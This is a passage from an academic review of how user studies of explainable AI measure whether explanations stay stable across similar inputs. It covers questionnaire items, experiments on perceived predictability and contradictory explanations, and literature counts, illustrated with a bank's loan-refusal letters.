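In this setting, the item measures perceived consistency, not perceived stability. The statement about debt would still be true if the two similar applicants received different main reasons, as long as debt mattered in most refusals. Participants could read all the summaries, correctly find no contradictions and never see that the individual attributions were unstable. If they did find a contradiction, it would be between two general claims, such as one that debt usually matters and another that it seldom does.

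### Asking doctors about stability

In a study of glaucoma diagnosis from eye images, Deperlioglu and colleagues (2022) asked doctors which method was "more stable". This is the most direct use of the word in the studies described here, but the doctors could have taken it to mean that a method highlights the same part of the eye each time, gives the same diagnosis for similar patients, or keeps working when an image is poor.

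Even if all the doctors were thinking of the highlighted regions, they would still have had to decide when a region should move. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, which appears in an image as the optic disc. The disc lies towards opposite sides of the image in left and right eyes, so a good explanation that highlights the disc has to highlight a different place in each. A heatmap that always coloured the same spot would look more consistent but be wrong for half of the eyes.

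Comparing two explanation methods has an advantage over rating one alone. If both explain the same model on the same images, difficult cases and erratic decisions by the model affect both. A doctor who finds one method much less consistent therefore has some reason to suspect that method rather than the model. The more consistent method may still be worse, because it may miss real changes in how the model decides.

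Khodabandehloo and colleagues (2021) report interviews about a system that detects wandering, a possible sign of cognitive decline. In an interview, a participant can point to two cases and say why their explanations should have matched, and the interviewer can ask whether some difference between the patients would justify the different explanations. Such remarks can be more informative than a rating, but they are hard to count. If a participant doesn't mention inconsistency, the explanations may have been consistent, or the subject may never have come up.

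In their healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues class these two studies and the one on mental states as measuring whether similar cases get similar explanations. They classified questions by what each one measured, whatever the original researchers called it. This is a sensible way to handle the field's inconsistent vocabulary, but it is generous here because neither "inconsistencies between explanations" nor "more stable" refers to similar cases. Participants may have been judging something else.

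### Questions that come close

Trust questionnaires often contain the words "predictable" and "reliable", but usually to describe the system rather than its explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, 2019) recommends a trust scale that includes both words. One statement describes the tool's outputs as "very predictable". Another calls the tool "very reliable" and adds, "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which makes it a statement about accuracy.

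A bank that refused every applicant could get the highest score for predictable outputs even if it picked the reasons in its letters at random. Conversely, an officer may be unable to predict close decisions but find that the letters always explain them the same way. The Perceived System Predictability scale is also about the system.

An older scale, from *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (Madsen and Gregor, 2000), comes closer to comparing cases. It includes the statement "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times." Applied to explanations, this would describe repeatability, not stability.

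Hoffman and colleagues also offer an explanation satisfaction scale, which asks people whether an explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for their goals. These statements are about the explanation, but a participant can rate all of them after reading only one explanation. The two loan applicants could each give their own letter the highest rating, as long as neither saw the other's.

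The XAI Experience Quality scale, which Wijekoon and colleagues published in 2024, is meant for people who receive several explanations while using a system. One of its 18 statements is about whether the explanations were consistent throughout. Of the general-purpose scales, this and the System Causability Scale come closest to covering reliability. But participants have to decide what should be consistent. If every explanation has the same layout and tone, a participant may agree with the statement without noticing that the main reason keeps changing.

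Two other items in the survey by Zhang and colleagues could be mistaken for measures of reliability. One is about whether an explanation contains "misleading, contradictory, irrelevant information". It covers contradictions within one letter, not between letters. It also combines three complaints, so a participant who agrees with it may only mean that the letter was too long.

The other item is "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation." Someone who can predict the next explanation has probably noticed a pattern in the earlier ones, so this item is more relevant to predictability than it first appears. But it measures only participants' confidence, and they may be wrong about what they could predict.

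### How the items compare

The table applies the four tests to each item. The column on similar pairs shows whether participants must have seen a pair of similar inputs to answer the item. If not, they can give a favourable rating without making the relevant comparison.

| Item and source | Explanation or system | Several cases or one | Requires a similar pair | Tells justified change from fault |
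|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations unpredictable across queries (Dey and colleagues) | Explanation | Several | No | No |
| No inconsistencies between explanations (System Causability Scale) | Explanation | Several, but one is enough to agree | No | No |
| Which method is "more stable" (Deperlioglu and colleagues) | Unclear | Several implied | No | Only partly, if both methods explain the same model |
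| Interview remarks (Khodabandehloo and colleagues) | Depends on the remark | Depends on the remark | No | Possible with follow-up questions |
| Trust in the reasons given (Polley and colleagues) | Explanation | Several | No | No |
| Outputs "very predictable" (Hoffman and colleagues) | System | Several | No | No |
| Same response under the same conditions (Madsen and Gregor) | System | Several occasions | No, identical conditions | No |
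| Explanation satisfaction (Hoffman and colleagues) | Explanation | One | No | No |
| Explanations consistent throughout (XAI Experience Quality scale) | Explanation | Several | No | No |
| Contradictory information (listed by Zhang and colleagues) | Explanation | One | No | No |
| Could provide a similar explanation (listed by Zhang and colleagues) | Explanation | Several implied | No | No |

None of the items requires participants to compare explanations for two similar inputs, although a study could supply such a pair without changing the wording. The seventh item of the System Causability Scale, "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", would be much more informative if officers rated it after reading the two loan applicants' letters side by side. The officers would still need to know how the model treated the two applications before they could say whether a difference between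 the letters was a fault.

Participants sometimes have that kind of knowledge because they caused the change themselves. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let healthcare experts edit the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. For example, they could remove diastolic blood pressure or exclude patients over 80. The system then retrained the model and updated the explanations on the screen.

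The researchers compared three sets of explanations in a quantitative study with 70 experts and a qualitative study with 30. One set described the training data, another showed decision rules and the importance of each risk factor, and the third combined the two. Experts with the combined set improved the model most. Explanations of the training data particularly helped experts understand what had changed after retraining.

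An expert who removes blood pressure should expect it to disappear from the list of risk factors. The loan officers have no such expectation, because nobody has told them what the model did differently for the second applicant. But *EXMOS* compares two versions of a model, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have noticed one model giving different reasons for two similar patients.

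## Whether people notice unreliable explanations

Researchers often assume that unstable explanations reduce people's trust in a system. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) argues that people expect the same logic in similar situations, so explanations that change drastically between similar inputs confuse them and lower their confidence. If this is right, perceived reliability follows actual reliability, and the bank could check its letters by asking its loan officers about them.

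People may not notice when explanations are unreliable. In 2023 experiments on language models by Chen and colleagues, participants' ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its consistency score. But participants rated each explanation on its own, so they had little chance to notice an inconsistency.

A direct test would show some participants stable explanations of similar inputs and others unstable ones, while keeping the model and its decisions the same. The experiments described here all vary something close to this instead, such as how random the decisions are or how much the explanations change after an update.

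### A scale for perceived predictability

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire about how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. The paper distinguishes epistemic, aleatory and effective predictability. The first two terms come from the theory of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when someone who has never seen a die cannot predict what it will do. Aleatory uncertainty is what remains about the next roll even when someone knows everything about dice.

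| Kind of predictability | What the person feels | Statements in the final scale |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | I have seen enough of the system | "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves"; a similar one about knowing likely responses from past ones |
| Aleatory | The system is not random | "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions"; "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" |
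| Effective | Overall, I can predict the system | "The system behaves in a predictable manner"; "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" |

A new loan officer at the bank who has seen three decisions lacks epistemic predictability, while an officer who has worked for ten years at a bank that decides partly by lottery lacks aleatory predictability. Schuff and colleagues argue that effective predictability covers more than these two combined.

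The researchers first asked 40 people, recruited online, what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one. They wrote 60 statements based on the answers and their own theory, then shortened the list in four steps.

| Step | People involved | Statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity | 6 | 40 |
| Participants put each statement in their own words and explained their ratings | 20 | 16 |
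| Further participants did the same with the revised statements | 5 | 12 |
| Participants rated a fictional system | 200 | 6 |

In the interviews, some people described their opinion as neutral but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers gave every point on the scale a verbal label. The final score is the average of the six ratings.

All six statements are about the system, not its explanations. Even the original 60 included nothing about whether explanations agree with each other. The closest of the final six is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions". A loan officer who has read both applicants' letters could strongly agree with it even though the letters give different reasons, because each reason is clear. The original list had a statement that the same input always gets the same decision, but this is about the repeatability of decisions, and it was not among the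 last 12.

### Coloured shapes and restaurant reviews

To test the scale, Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people a fictional classifier that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The five versions differed in how many examples participants saw and how randomly the classifier behaved. In one, blue circles sometimes went into A and sometimes into B. Participants predicted the class of three shapes and then rated the statements.

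Their ratings followed the classifier's actual predictability. People who saw the most predictable version rated it about 2 points higher on the 7-point scale than people who saw the most random one. Differences between versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Smaller differences were harder to detect. Doubling the number of examples raised the score by 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The scores for the three kinds of predictability were also strongly correlated (0.88 to 0.90), so in practice the scale measures one general sense of predictability.

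A second study, with another 200 people, used a simple working system that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. It added up a score for each word and called the review positive if the total was above zero. This led to systematic errors, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive and "Not bad!" as negative. Participants saw 20 reviews with the system's decisions, predicted its decisions on new reviews, and filled in the questionnaires.

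The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw a version without randomness. They got no explanation, a heatmap that coloured the important words, or a bar chart of the same information, and half of these groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups got no explanations and saw a version that added medium or high random noise to the word scores.

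Noise made people's predictions of the system much less accurate, but it had no significant effect on how predictable they felt the system was. People who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the system than people who saw bar charts of the same importance values, but the format made no significant difference to how accurate their predictions were. The results don't show whether heatmaps raised this feeling or bar charts lowered it.

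Across all participants, perceived predictability and correct predictions were almost uncorrelated (0.05). But in a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the system predicted it somewhat better, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

People noticed randomness with shapes but apparently not with reviews. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this was due to an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate one's understanding of something. Participants had their own opinions on whether a review was positive, and may have mistaken those opinions for knowledge of the system. They had no such opinions about which class a blue circle belonged to.

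The finding about noise is weaker than it first appears. With 25 people per group and ratings this varied, a drop must be about 0.7 points or more for a comparison of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The statistical model also controlled for scores on another questionnaire, which partly measures perceived predictability and had a correlation of 0.86 with the new scale. If noise lowered both scores, controlling for the other questionnaire could hide the entire effect of noise on the new scale.

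Participants also had few chances to see the randomness, because only two sentences among the 20 examples appeared twice. Even if the noise had made every decision a coin toss, the decisions would have matched for both sentences a quarter of the time.

The study provides evidence that people's sense of how predictable a system is can fail to match its behaviour. The study's main limitation here is that the groups with noise saw no explanations, so nobody saw unstable ones. It therefore cannot show whether people would have noticed them.

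### Contradictions inside one answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants did see faulty explanations from language models. In the first, 16 people thought aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those.

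Inconsistencies made some participants more careful. One answer contradicted itself by claiming that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. Other inconsistencies appeared between answers. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed and reached the correct answer after three more rounds of questions.

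The second study was an experiment with 308 people, and the researchers had registered their plan for it in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Half of the answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got it right.

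Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether or not it was right. When no sources were linked, an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. The table shows how people responded to wrong answers, combining answers with and without links to sources.

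| Response to wrong answers | No explanation | Explanation without a contradiction | Explanation with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 73.2% | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Answered correctly | 26.8% | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 5.59 | 5.13 |

Explanations usually made an answer more persuasive, but a contradiction cancelled that effect. Even so, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer when the contradiction was visible, and they rated its justification far higher than that of an answer with no explanation. In their written comments, 19 of the 308 participants mentioned disagreeing with Theta because it contradicted itself.

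The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment arose unplanned when a language model generated the answers. They therefore appeared only in the explanations for three particular questions, and people may have been more sceptical about those questions anyway. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't test whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers. If they do, contradictions would help only when the system is wrong. An earlier, smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per group, also found that inconsistent explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong answers.

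People checking facts with AI report similar reactions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), one participant said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence. Participants who saw explanations said they treated logical fallacies in them as a warning sign.

In the experiment with Theta, each contradiction was inside a single answer. A bank letter would have the same flaw if it refused a loan because of heavy debt and then listed the applicant's debt as zero. A loan officer could catch that by reading the one letter carefully. The letters to the two similar applicants each make sense alone, so an officer would have to remember the first while reading the second to notice the conflict. If most people accept a wrong answer despite a contradiction within one paragraph, they seem unlikely to do better when the conflicting statements are in separate letters.

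### LIME and SHAP near a decision boundary

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people had to apply an explanation of one case to the next. Of the 46 participants, all with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. A neural network used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. The researchers hid the features' names because people in a trial run had relied on what they already believed about things like crime rates.

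Participants studied explanations for three low-price homes. They then answered four questions about how the features affected the model's decision on another low-price home far from the decision boundary, and the same four questions about one close to it. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I do not know" earned 0.

| Explanation method | Average score, home far from the boundary | Average score, home near the boundary |
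|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

The drop for SHAP was statistically significant, and the small rise for LIME was not. Since explanations can change sharply near a boundary, a plausible reason for the drop is that the features' effects on the near home no longer matched what people had learned from the three examples. But the researchers did not measure how stable the explanations were, and they used only one home in each position, so some other difference between the two homes could have caused the drop.

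Participants' impressions did not match their scores. The researchers asked 20 of them which home was harder, and 15 chose the one far from the boundary. One explained that by the second home it had become clear how to use the visualisations. Yet none of these 15 had answered the questions about the home near the boundary correctly. They had become more comfortable with the explanations and mistook this for understanding.

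In a later part of the experiment, participants predicted the model's decisions on two homes that it had misclassified. They then saw more explanations of cases near the boundary, including other misclassified homes, and predicted the same two decisions again. Their scores improved with both methods, and more with LIME. This fits the idea that people learn more from explanations when they can compare contrasting cases, although they were also answering the same questions for the second time.

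Some participants complained about inconsistency without being asked about it. LIME might explain one low-price classification by the first feature having a value between 0.26 and 0.36, and another by it having a value below 0.26. Jalali and colleagues report that this confused many participants, though their account of the interviews describes only one such complaint in detail. They recommend that explanations be consistent.

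This is the closest people came in these experiments to noticing, on their own, that a method explains similar cases differently. But both explanations could be accurate, because the two homes had different values for the feature and each explanation correctly gave the range its home fell into. The participants noticed that the explanations differed, but couldn't tell from this whether the method was at fault.

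The scale of SHAP's charts changed from one home to the next, so a long bar in one chart could stand for a smaller effect than a short bar in another. Eight participants said the charts confused them. With such charts, people may see instability where the numbers barely differ, or miss it where they differ a lot.

### New reasons for the same advice

The experiments in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) come closest to varying the stability of explanations. They changed how similar a model's explanations were before and after an update, while its predictions stayed the same.

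In the first experiment, participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. They guessed first, then saw the AI's prediction and the two features that SHAP ranked highest, and then made a final decision. The first 15 mushrooms repeated three patterns so people could learn how the model appeared to make its predictions. For example, it predicted that mushrooms with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills were poisonous.

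The researchers then announced an update and divided participants into three groups. In each group, a different updated model explained the remaining 15 mushrooms. On average, 100%, 60% or 10% of the top two features in its explanations matched those the old model would have given. In the 10% group, the AI would still predict that a mushroom with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills was poisonous, but it would usually point to two other features.

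At the end, participants rated a statement that the updated model used "very different features" from the old one. In a second set of experiments, participants followed the same procedure but predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, a subject the researchers expected them to know more about than mushrooms.

In both settings, people noticed when the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that the change affected how often they followed the AI's advice. In the loan experiments, their stated trust and satisfaction rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted common knowledge about loans better or worse than the old ones. A larger change went with more trust when the old explanations had conflicted with that knowledge and the new ones fitted it, but with less trust when the old explanations had been sensible.

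These results come from two versions of a model, and participants knew about the update, so they could attribute any change to it. The two loan applicants' letters come from one model, with no announced reason to differ. Loan officers might therefore object more strongly if they noticed a difference, but they would also be less likely to notice one, since no announcement would prompt them to look.

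### Two models or two teaching assistants

How people react to inconsistency also depends on who gives the explanations. In Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the researchers interviewed 20 experts in how people learn and showed them increasingly inconsistent pairs of explanations about students. Sometimes the pair came from two AI models and sometimes from two teaching assistants, but the teaching situation was otherwise the same.

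The experts were much more sensitive to inconsistencies between the models than between the teaching assistants. Since the teaching situations were identical, the difference probably came from what the experts expected of each. People may expect two colleagues to disagree about a student but two computers to agree. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 interviews.

Other studies also present conflicting explanations together. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed 25 researchers and engineers explanations of the same prediction from two methods at a time, covering 15 pairs of methods. They asked participants whether the explanations disagreed and, if so, which one they would rely on. This is a good test of how people resolve a disagreement, but it can't show whether they would have noticed it without being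 asked.

In an experiment on spotting fake reviews in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), some participants saw one model's explanation, then a second model's opposite prediction and the explanation for it. Because the predictions differed as well as the explanations, a participant who became more cautious may have been reacting only to the second prediction.

### Missed, or noticed and not recorded

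These experiments leave two possible reasons why perceived reliability can fail to match actual reliability. People may miss instability unless they see the explanations side by side, or they may notice it but the researchers' questions and behavioural measures don't capture it.

The contrast between shapes and reviews favours the first reading. The same six statements detected randomness when participants could see identical shapes in different classes, but not when only two sentences were repeated among 20 examples. The questionnaire is therefore not the obvious explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people also had their own opinions about the reviews. Many people accepted Theta's contradictory answers, which suggests that people miss, or at least disregard, some inconsistencies even when everything needed to detect them is on one screen.

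Wang and Yin's participants saw the mushrooms one at a time and still noticed that the reasons had changed, so a strict version of the first reading is wrong. But they had a lot of help. Three patterns repeated over 15 tasks, the participants were told about an update, and a question described the change for them. The announcement alone can't explain the result, because every group heard it and the groups differed in how much change they reported. A loan officer who reads letters to very different applicants over several weeks has no repeated pattern to remember and no reason to look for a change.

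The same experiments are also the best evidence for the second reading. Participants reported that the explanations had changed but kept following the advice as before. If the researchers had recorded only how often people followed the advice, they might have concluded that nobody noticed. The interviews with education experts also suggest that people may react mildly to a disagreement they have noticed, since the experts reacted much less strongly when the explanations came from teaching assistants.

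Trust questionnaires are a particularly indirect way to detect reactions to explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, participants' trust in the AI accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations to decide. In the study of restaurant reviews, participants rated predictability higher with heatmaps than with bar charts, but trust lower. Used alone, the two questionnaires would have led researchers to opposite conclusions.

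Both readings are partly right, but they apply at different stages. People first need a way to compare the explanations, either a display that shows them together or a pattern they have learned. If they notice a difference, a question about the explanations is much more likely to reveal it than a question about trust or a count of how often they follow advice. If the bank gave its officers the two applicants' letters on different days and then asked how much they trusted the system, it would probably find no sign of the problem. This is a prediction from related experiments, none of which tested one model's explanations of similar inputs.

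Instability could even raise trust. In the loan experiments, trust rose when new explanations fitted common knowledge better than the old ones. If an officer believes that debt matters most, and an unstable method switches from job history to debt for the second applicant, the officer might trust the system more after reading the second letter, even though the change in reasons was a fault in the method.

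## How rarely user studies measure reliability, and why

Four reviews show that researchers seldom ask participants about the reliability of explanations. Zhang and colleagues found one article that did so, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found three studies. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) lists 30 properties that researchers have measured with participants, but stability across inputs is not one of them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts papers into four broad groups, none about reliability.

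| Review | Studies covered | What the reviewers counted | Reliability | Trust | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 articles with 121 user studies of information systems, such as search engines and recommenders | 126 measurements of explanations themselves, leaving out their effects on users | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare studies, all with a real AI model | Studies that measured each property, whatever the original researchers called it | 3 | 31 | 33 |
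| Kim, Maathuis and Sent | 77 studies in 73 papers, on systems that support decisions using tables or text | Studies that measured each of 30 properties | 0 | 46 | 31 |
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers from nine computer science conferences | Papers in each of four groups: trust, understanding, usability and the performance of people working with AI | No group | 31 | 44 |

For Rong and colleagues, the last two figures are the numbers of papers that their overview lists under each heading.

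The first two reviews identified four different studies that measured reliability, the ones described earlier on fiction search, glaucoma, mental states and wandering. Such studies make up 1% of the articles in one review and about 4% of the 82 healthcare studies in the other. Researchers in those 82 studies measured trust ten times as often as reliability.

### How search terms and coding affect the counts

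Kim, Maathuis and Sent searched for papers whose abstracts mention explainable AI and also contain "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or a word beginning with "trust". They note that this may have skewed their sample towards studies of trust and understanding. Consistent with this, 60% of their studies measured trust, compared with 32% of the papers found by Rong and colleagues, who used general search terms such as "explanation" and "user study". Kim, Maathuis and Sent's search would have found a paper on stable explanations only if its abstract also contained one of their chosen words. They also excluded systems that work on images, so the glaucoma study would have been left out regardless of its abstract.

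The rules for classifying measurements matter at least as much. Zhang and colleagues counted questions about trust in the explanation but not questions about trust in the system, so trust accounts for only 4 of their 126 measurements. Depending on the rules, trust can therefore look rarely measured or like the most common measurement, but reliability looks rarely measured under all of them.

However, two of the reviews had no good way to record it. Kim, Maathuis and Sent distinguish the quality of an explanation in use from its "a priori" quality, which developers judge before anyone uses the system. They put stability and repeatability, which they call continuity and consistency, in the a priori category, and they leave that category out because researchers do not evaluate it with users. Their count of zero is partly a result of this definition. Rong and colleagues had to fit every measure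 into one of four groups. They list one paper in which explanations improved "reliability" and file it under usability, but the entry doesn't show whether the word refers to the system or to its explanations.

The reviews that counted reliability may have overcounted or undercounted it somewhat. The count of three healthcare studies is generous, since none of them clearly asked about similar cases. But Zhang and colleagues also found eight measurements of "quality", some of which used the System Causability Scale, which includes an item on inconsistencies between explanations. Even if all eight used that scale, counting them as reliability would raise the total to only 9 of 126 measurements, or 7%.

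Searching for the word "reliability" would not have given a better figure. Two of the healthcare studies asked participants how reliable and predictable the system was, but these questions did not ask about explanations. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sensibly classed them as measuring how competent the model seemed.

All four searches ended by May 2024, so the counts cannot show whether researchers have paid more attention to reliability since then. Zhang and colleagues also warn that they may have missed recent work on language models.

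Researchers who did not measure reliability usually measured something else, often trust or understanding. A convincing reason has to explain why they measured those things but not reliability, and several of the proposed reasons explain this poorly.

### Checking stability before involving users

The reason researchers give most openly for leaving stability out of user studies is that it is a mathematical property, to be checked before users are involved. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar about evaluating explanations. The specialists there proposed checking faithfulness and stability first, to make sure that an explanation is "mathematically sound" before testing its quality in user studies.

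Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues take the same view of three other properties, including repeatability, which none of the 82 healthcare studies measured. They believe this is because these properties belong to the mathematics of the explanation method. They do not extend this argument to stability, which they treat as measurable both with a formula and through users' perceptions.

There are good reasons to calculate reliability before running a user study. If each explanation takes 10 seconds, the bank can produce 8,640 in a day, while 24 loan officers who read ten letters each will cover at most 240. Participants' impressions can also be wrong, as when people felt able to predict a noisy review classifier about as well as a steady one. And a user study of an untested explanation method is hard to interpret. If the officers find the letters confusing, the researchers will have used the officers'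 time without learning whether the cause was the wording or the method's random variation.

Participants in user studies often have little time. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers to identify the properties they can measure without participants and save participants' time for the rest. They give the example of a 20-question survey, which is too long for someone with five minutes.

But researchers still have reason to involve users after calculating stability. Stumpf and colleagues themselves class stability as both objective and subjective, because people may have to define or validate what counts as a similar input or explanation.

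For example, suppose the bank's letters give one pair of similar applicants the main reasons "total debt" and "monthly repayments", and another pair "total debt" and "short time in the job". A formula that compares only the top feature gives both pairs an overlap of zero. But the difference hardly matters to the first pair, because both would respond by paying off debt, while it matters a great deal to the second, because one would pay off debt and the other would wait. A better formula could treat debt and repayments as the same reason, but somebody would first have to ask applicants or loan officers which reasons they consider interchangeable.

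People may also want some explanations to change between similar inputs. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a study of rehabilitation exercises in which participants wanted explanations to show what separates one outcome from another, especially for a patient on the "edge of two classes". Such explanations would score lower on a stability measure that penalises every change.

Kim, Maathuis and Sent already allow for this kind of double measurement of correctness. They classify an explanation's objective correctness as an a priori quality and list the correctness that users perceive as a separate property. The two may not match, they explain, since users can find an incorrect explanation understandable and trustworthy. Their scheme includes stability only as an a priori quality, although people's impressions of it can be just as mistaken.

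There is also little evidence that researchers check stability first. Among the 82 healthcare studies, only the one on mental states measured it with a formula, and none of the papers mentioned repeatability. Some researchers may have run such checks without reporting them, or relied on tests by the method's developers. But stability depends on the model and the data as well as the method, so a good stability score for SHAP on German loan data is a poor guide to how stable SHAP will be on a hospital's patient data.

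Researchers sometimes ask users about a property even when it is mathematical. Faithfulness is at least as mathematical as stability, yet Zhang and colleagues found 14 measurements of accuracy and fidelity and only one of reliability. The accuracy and fidelity category is broad and includes questions about whether an explanation seems reasonable. Even so, the gap suggests a practical difference. A participant can form an opinion about accuracy after reading one explanation, but needs at least two to form an opinion about reliability.

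The healthcare studies show a similar pattern. In 11 studies, researchers measured whether the information in explanations was correct by medical standards, and in 25 they measured whether it was what users expected. A doctor can judge either from a single explanation.

### Few cases and hardly any similar pairs

The way researchers design studies suggests a second reason, though the reviewers don't state it. If participants see only a few unrelated cases, they have little basis for judging reliability, and researchers have little reason to ask about it.

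Suppose a loan officer reads ten letters about randomly chosen applicants, and 1% of all possible pairs of applicants are similar. The ten letters form 45 pairs, because the first can be paired with nine others, the second with eight more, and so on. Each pair has a 99% chance of not being similar. If the pairs are treated as independent, the chance that the officer sees at least one similar pair is

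$$1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 0.36$$

In general, for $n$ letters and a share $p$ of similar pairs, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

The table gives the result for other numbers of letters and other shares.

| Share of pairs that are similar | 3 letters | 5 letters | 10 letters | 20 letters | 30 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 17% | 35% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 36% | 85% | 99% |
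| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The chance of seeing a similar pair rises quickly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of letters. Twenty letters form 190 pairs, more than four times as many as ten letters. If 1% of pairs are similar, an officer would need to read 25 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Pairs are not really independent, because if one applicant resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first will often resemble the third as well. This makes little difference in the earlier example of 100 equally common kinds of application, where the chance of seeing a similar pair among ten letters was 37%. It matters more when similar applicants are concentrated in one group. Suppose a tenth of applicants are newly qualified nurses with nearly identical finances, and no other two applicants are alike. Then 1% of pairs are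 still similar, but that chance falls to 26%.

The two explanations in a similar pair may also agree, which leaves the officer with no inconsistency to notice. If half of similar pairs get different main reasons, about 20% of officers will see a pair whose reasons differ, compared with the 36% who see any similar pair. If officers notice only half of these differences, about 11% will have anything to report. In a study with 24 officers who each read their own random set of ten letters, that is two or three people.

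The result could be worse if the researchers choose ten letters at random and show the same ten to every officer. There is then a 64% chance that no officer sees a similar pair, and recruiting more officers would not change that. Researchers who tried out a question about consistency in such a study would probably get favourable answers even for an unstable method, and might see little point in keeping the question.

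Researchers often choose cases deliberately, which can make similar pairs more or less common. In eight of the healthcare studies, they considered difficulty when choosing cases. Including both easy and hard cases probably makes similar pairs rarer, while choosing patients who share a rare condition could make them more common.

Showing each participant few cases can be realistic. A loan applicant usually gets one letter and never sees anyone else's, so a study that shows each participant one letter reproduces the applicant's situation well. The same design is unrealistic for loan officers or doctors, who see many cases over months of work. In 75 of the 82 healthcare studies, participants had medical training, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that most of the studies tested a prototype on a single occasion. They give this as a reason why so few measured reliance on the system, which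 develops with repeated use. The same reasoning applies to reliability, because a doctor is more likely to see similar patients over several months than in a single session.

A study's purpose may also affect whether it measures stability. Stumpf and colleagues count stability among the most important criteria for people who audit a system or assess its capabilities, and also list it for people who want to improve a model. Decision support was the most common purpose in healthcare, featuring in 50 of the 82 studies. But 24 studies assessed a system's capabilities and another was an audit, so many studies had a suitable purpose and still did not measure stability.

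Comparison groups can also lead researchers to measure trust rather than consistency. Rong and colleagues sensibly recommend including a group that sees no explanations, because comparing two explanation methods cannot show whether either is better than no explanation. People in that group can say how much they trust the system, but they cannot judge whether its explanations were consistent. This can be only part of the reason, because they cannot rate their satisfaction with explanations either, yet satisfaction was the third most common property in the review by Kim, Maathuis and Sent, appearing in 22 of their 77 studies.

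### Mock-ups and prepared explanations

Some researchers write an AI model's predictions or explanations themselves and present them as the system's output, without running a model. Of the 73 papers that Kim, Maathuis and Sent reviewed, 30 used explanations in the form of rules, and in 10 of those the rules were mock-ups.

Researchers who write every letter themselves also decide how consistent the letters are. If they want the bank's letters to look sensible, they will naturally give the two similar applicants the same main reason. The participants then have no instability to notice, and asking about it would only test whether the researchers were careful. The reviewers do not give this as a reason why studies neglect reliability, but it follows from how mock-ups work.

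The use of simulated AI cannot explain much of the neglect, though. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues accepted only studies with a real model and with explanations from a repeatable computational process. At the last stage of selection, they rejected 19 papers because a person had simulated the AI. They still found only three studies of similar explanations among the remaining 82.

Prepared explanations can also hide instability, even when a real method produced them. Zhang and colleagues examined 86 explanation designs and found that 42 were not interactive, such as prepared texts or screenshots. A researcher choosing screenshots may leave out any that look odd, and those could include the best evidence of instability. Participants also cannot check consistency themselves, for example by raising an applicant's income by 2% and asking for a new explanation.

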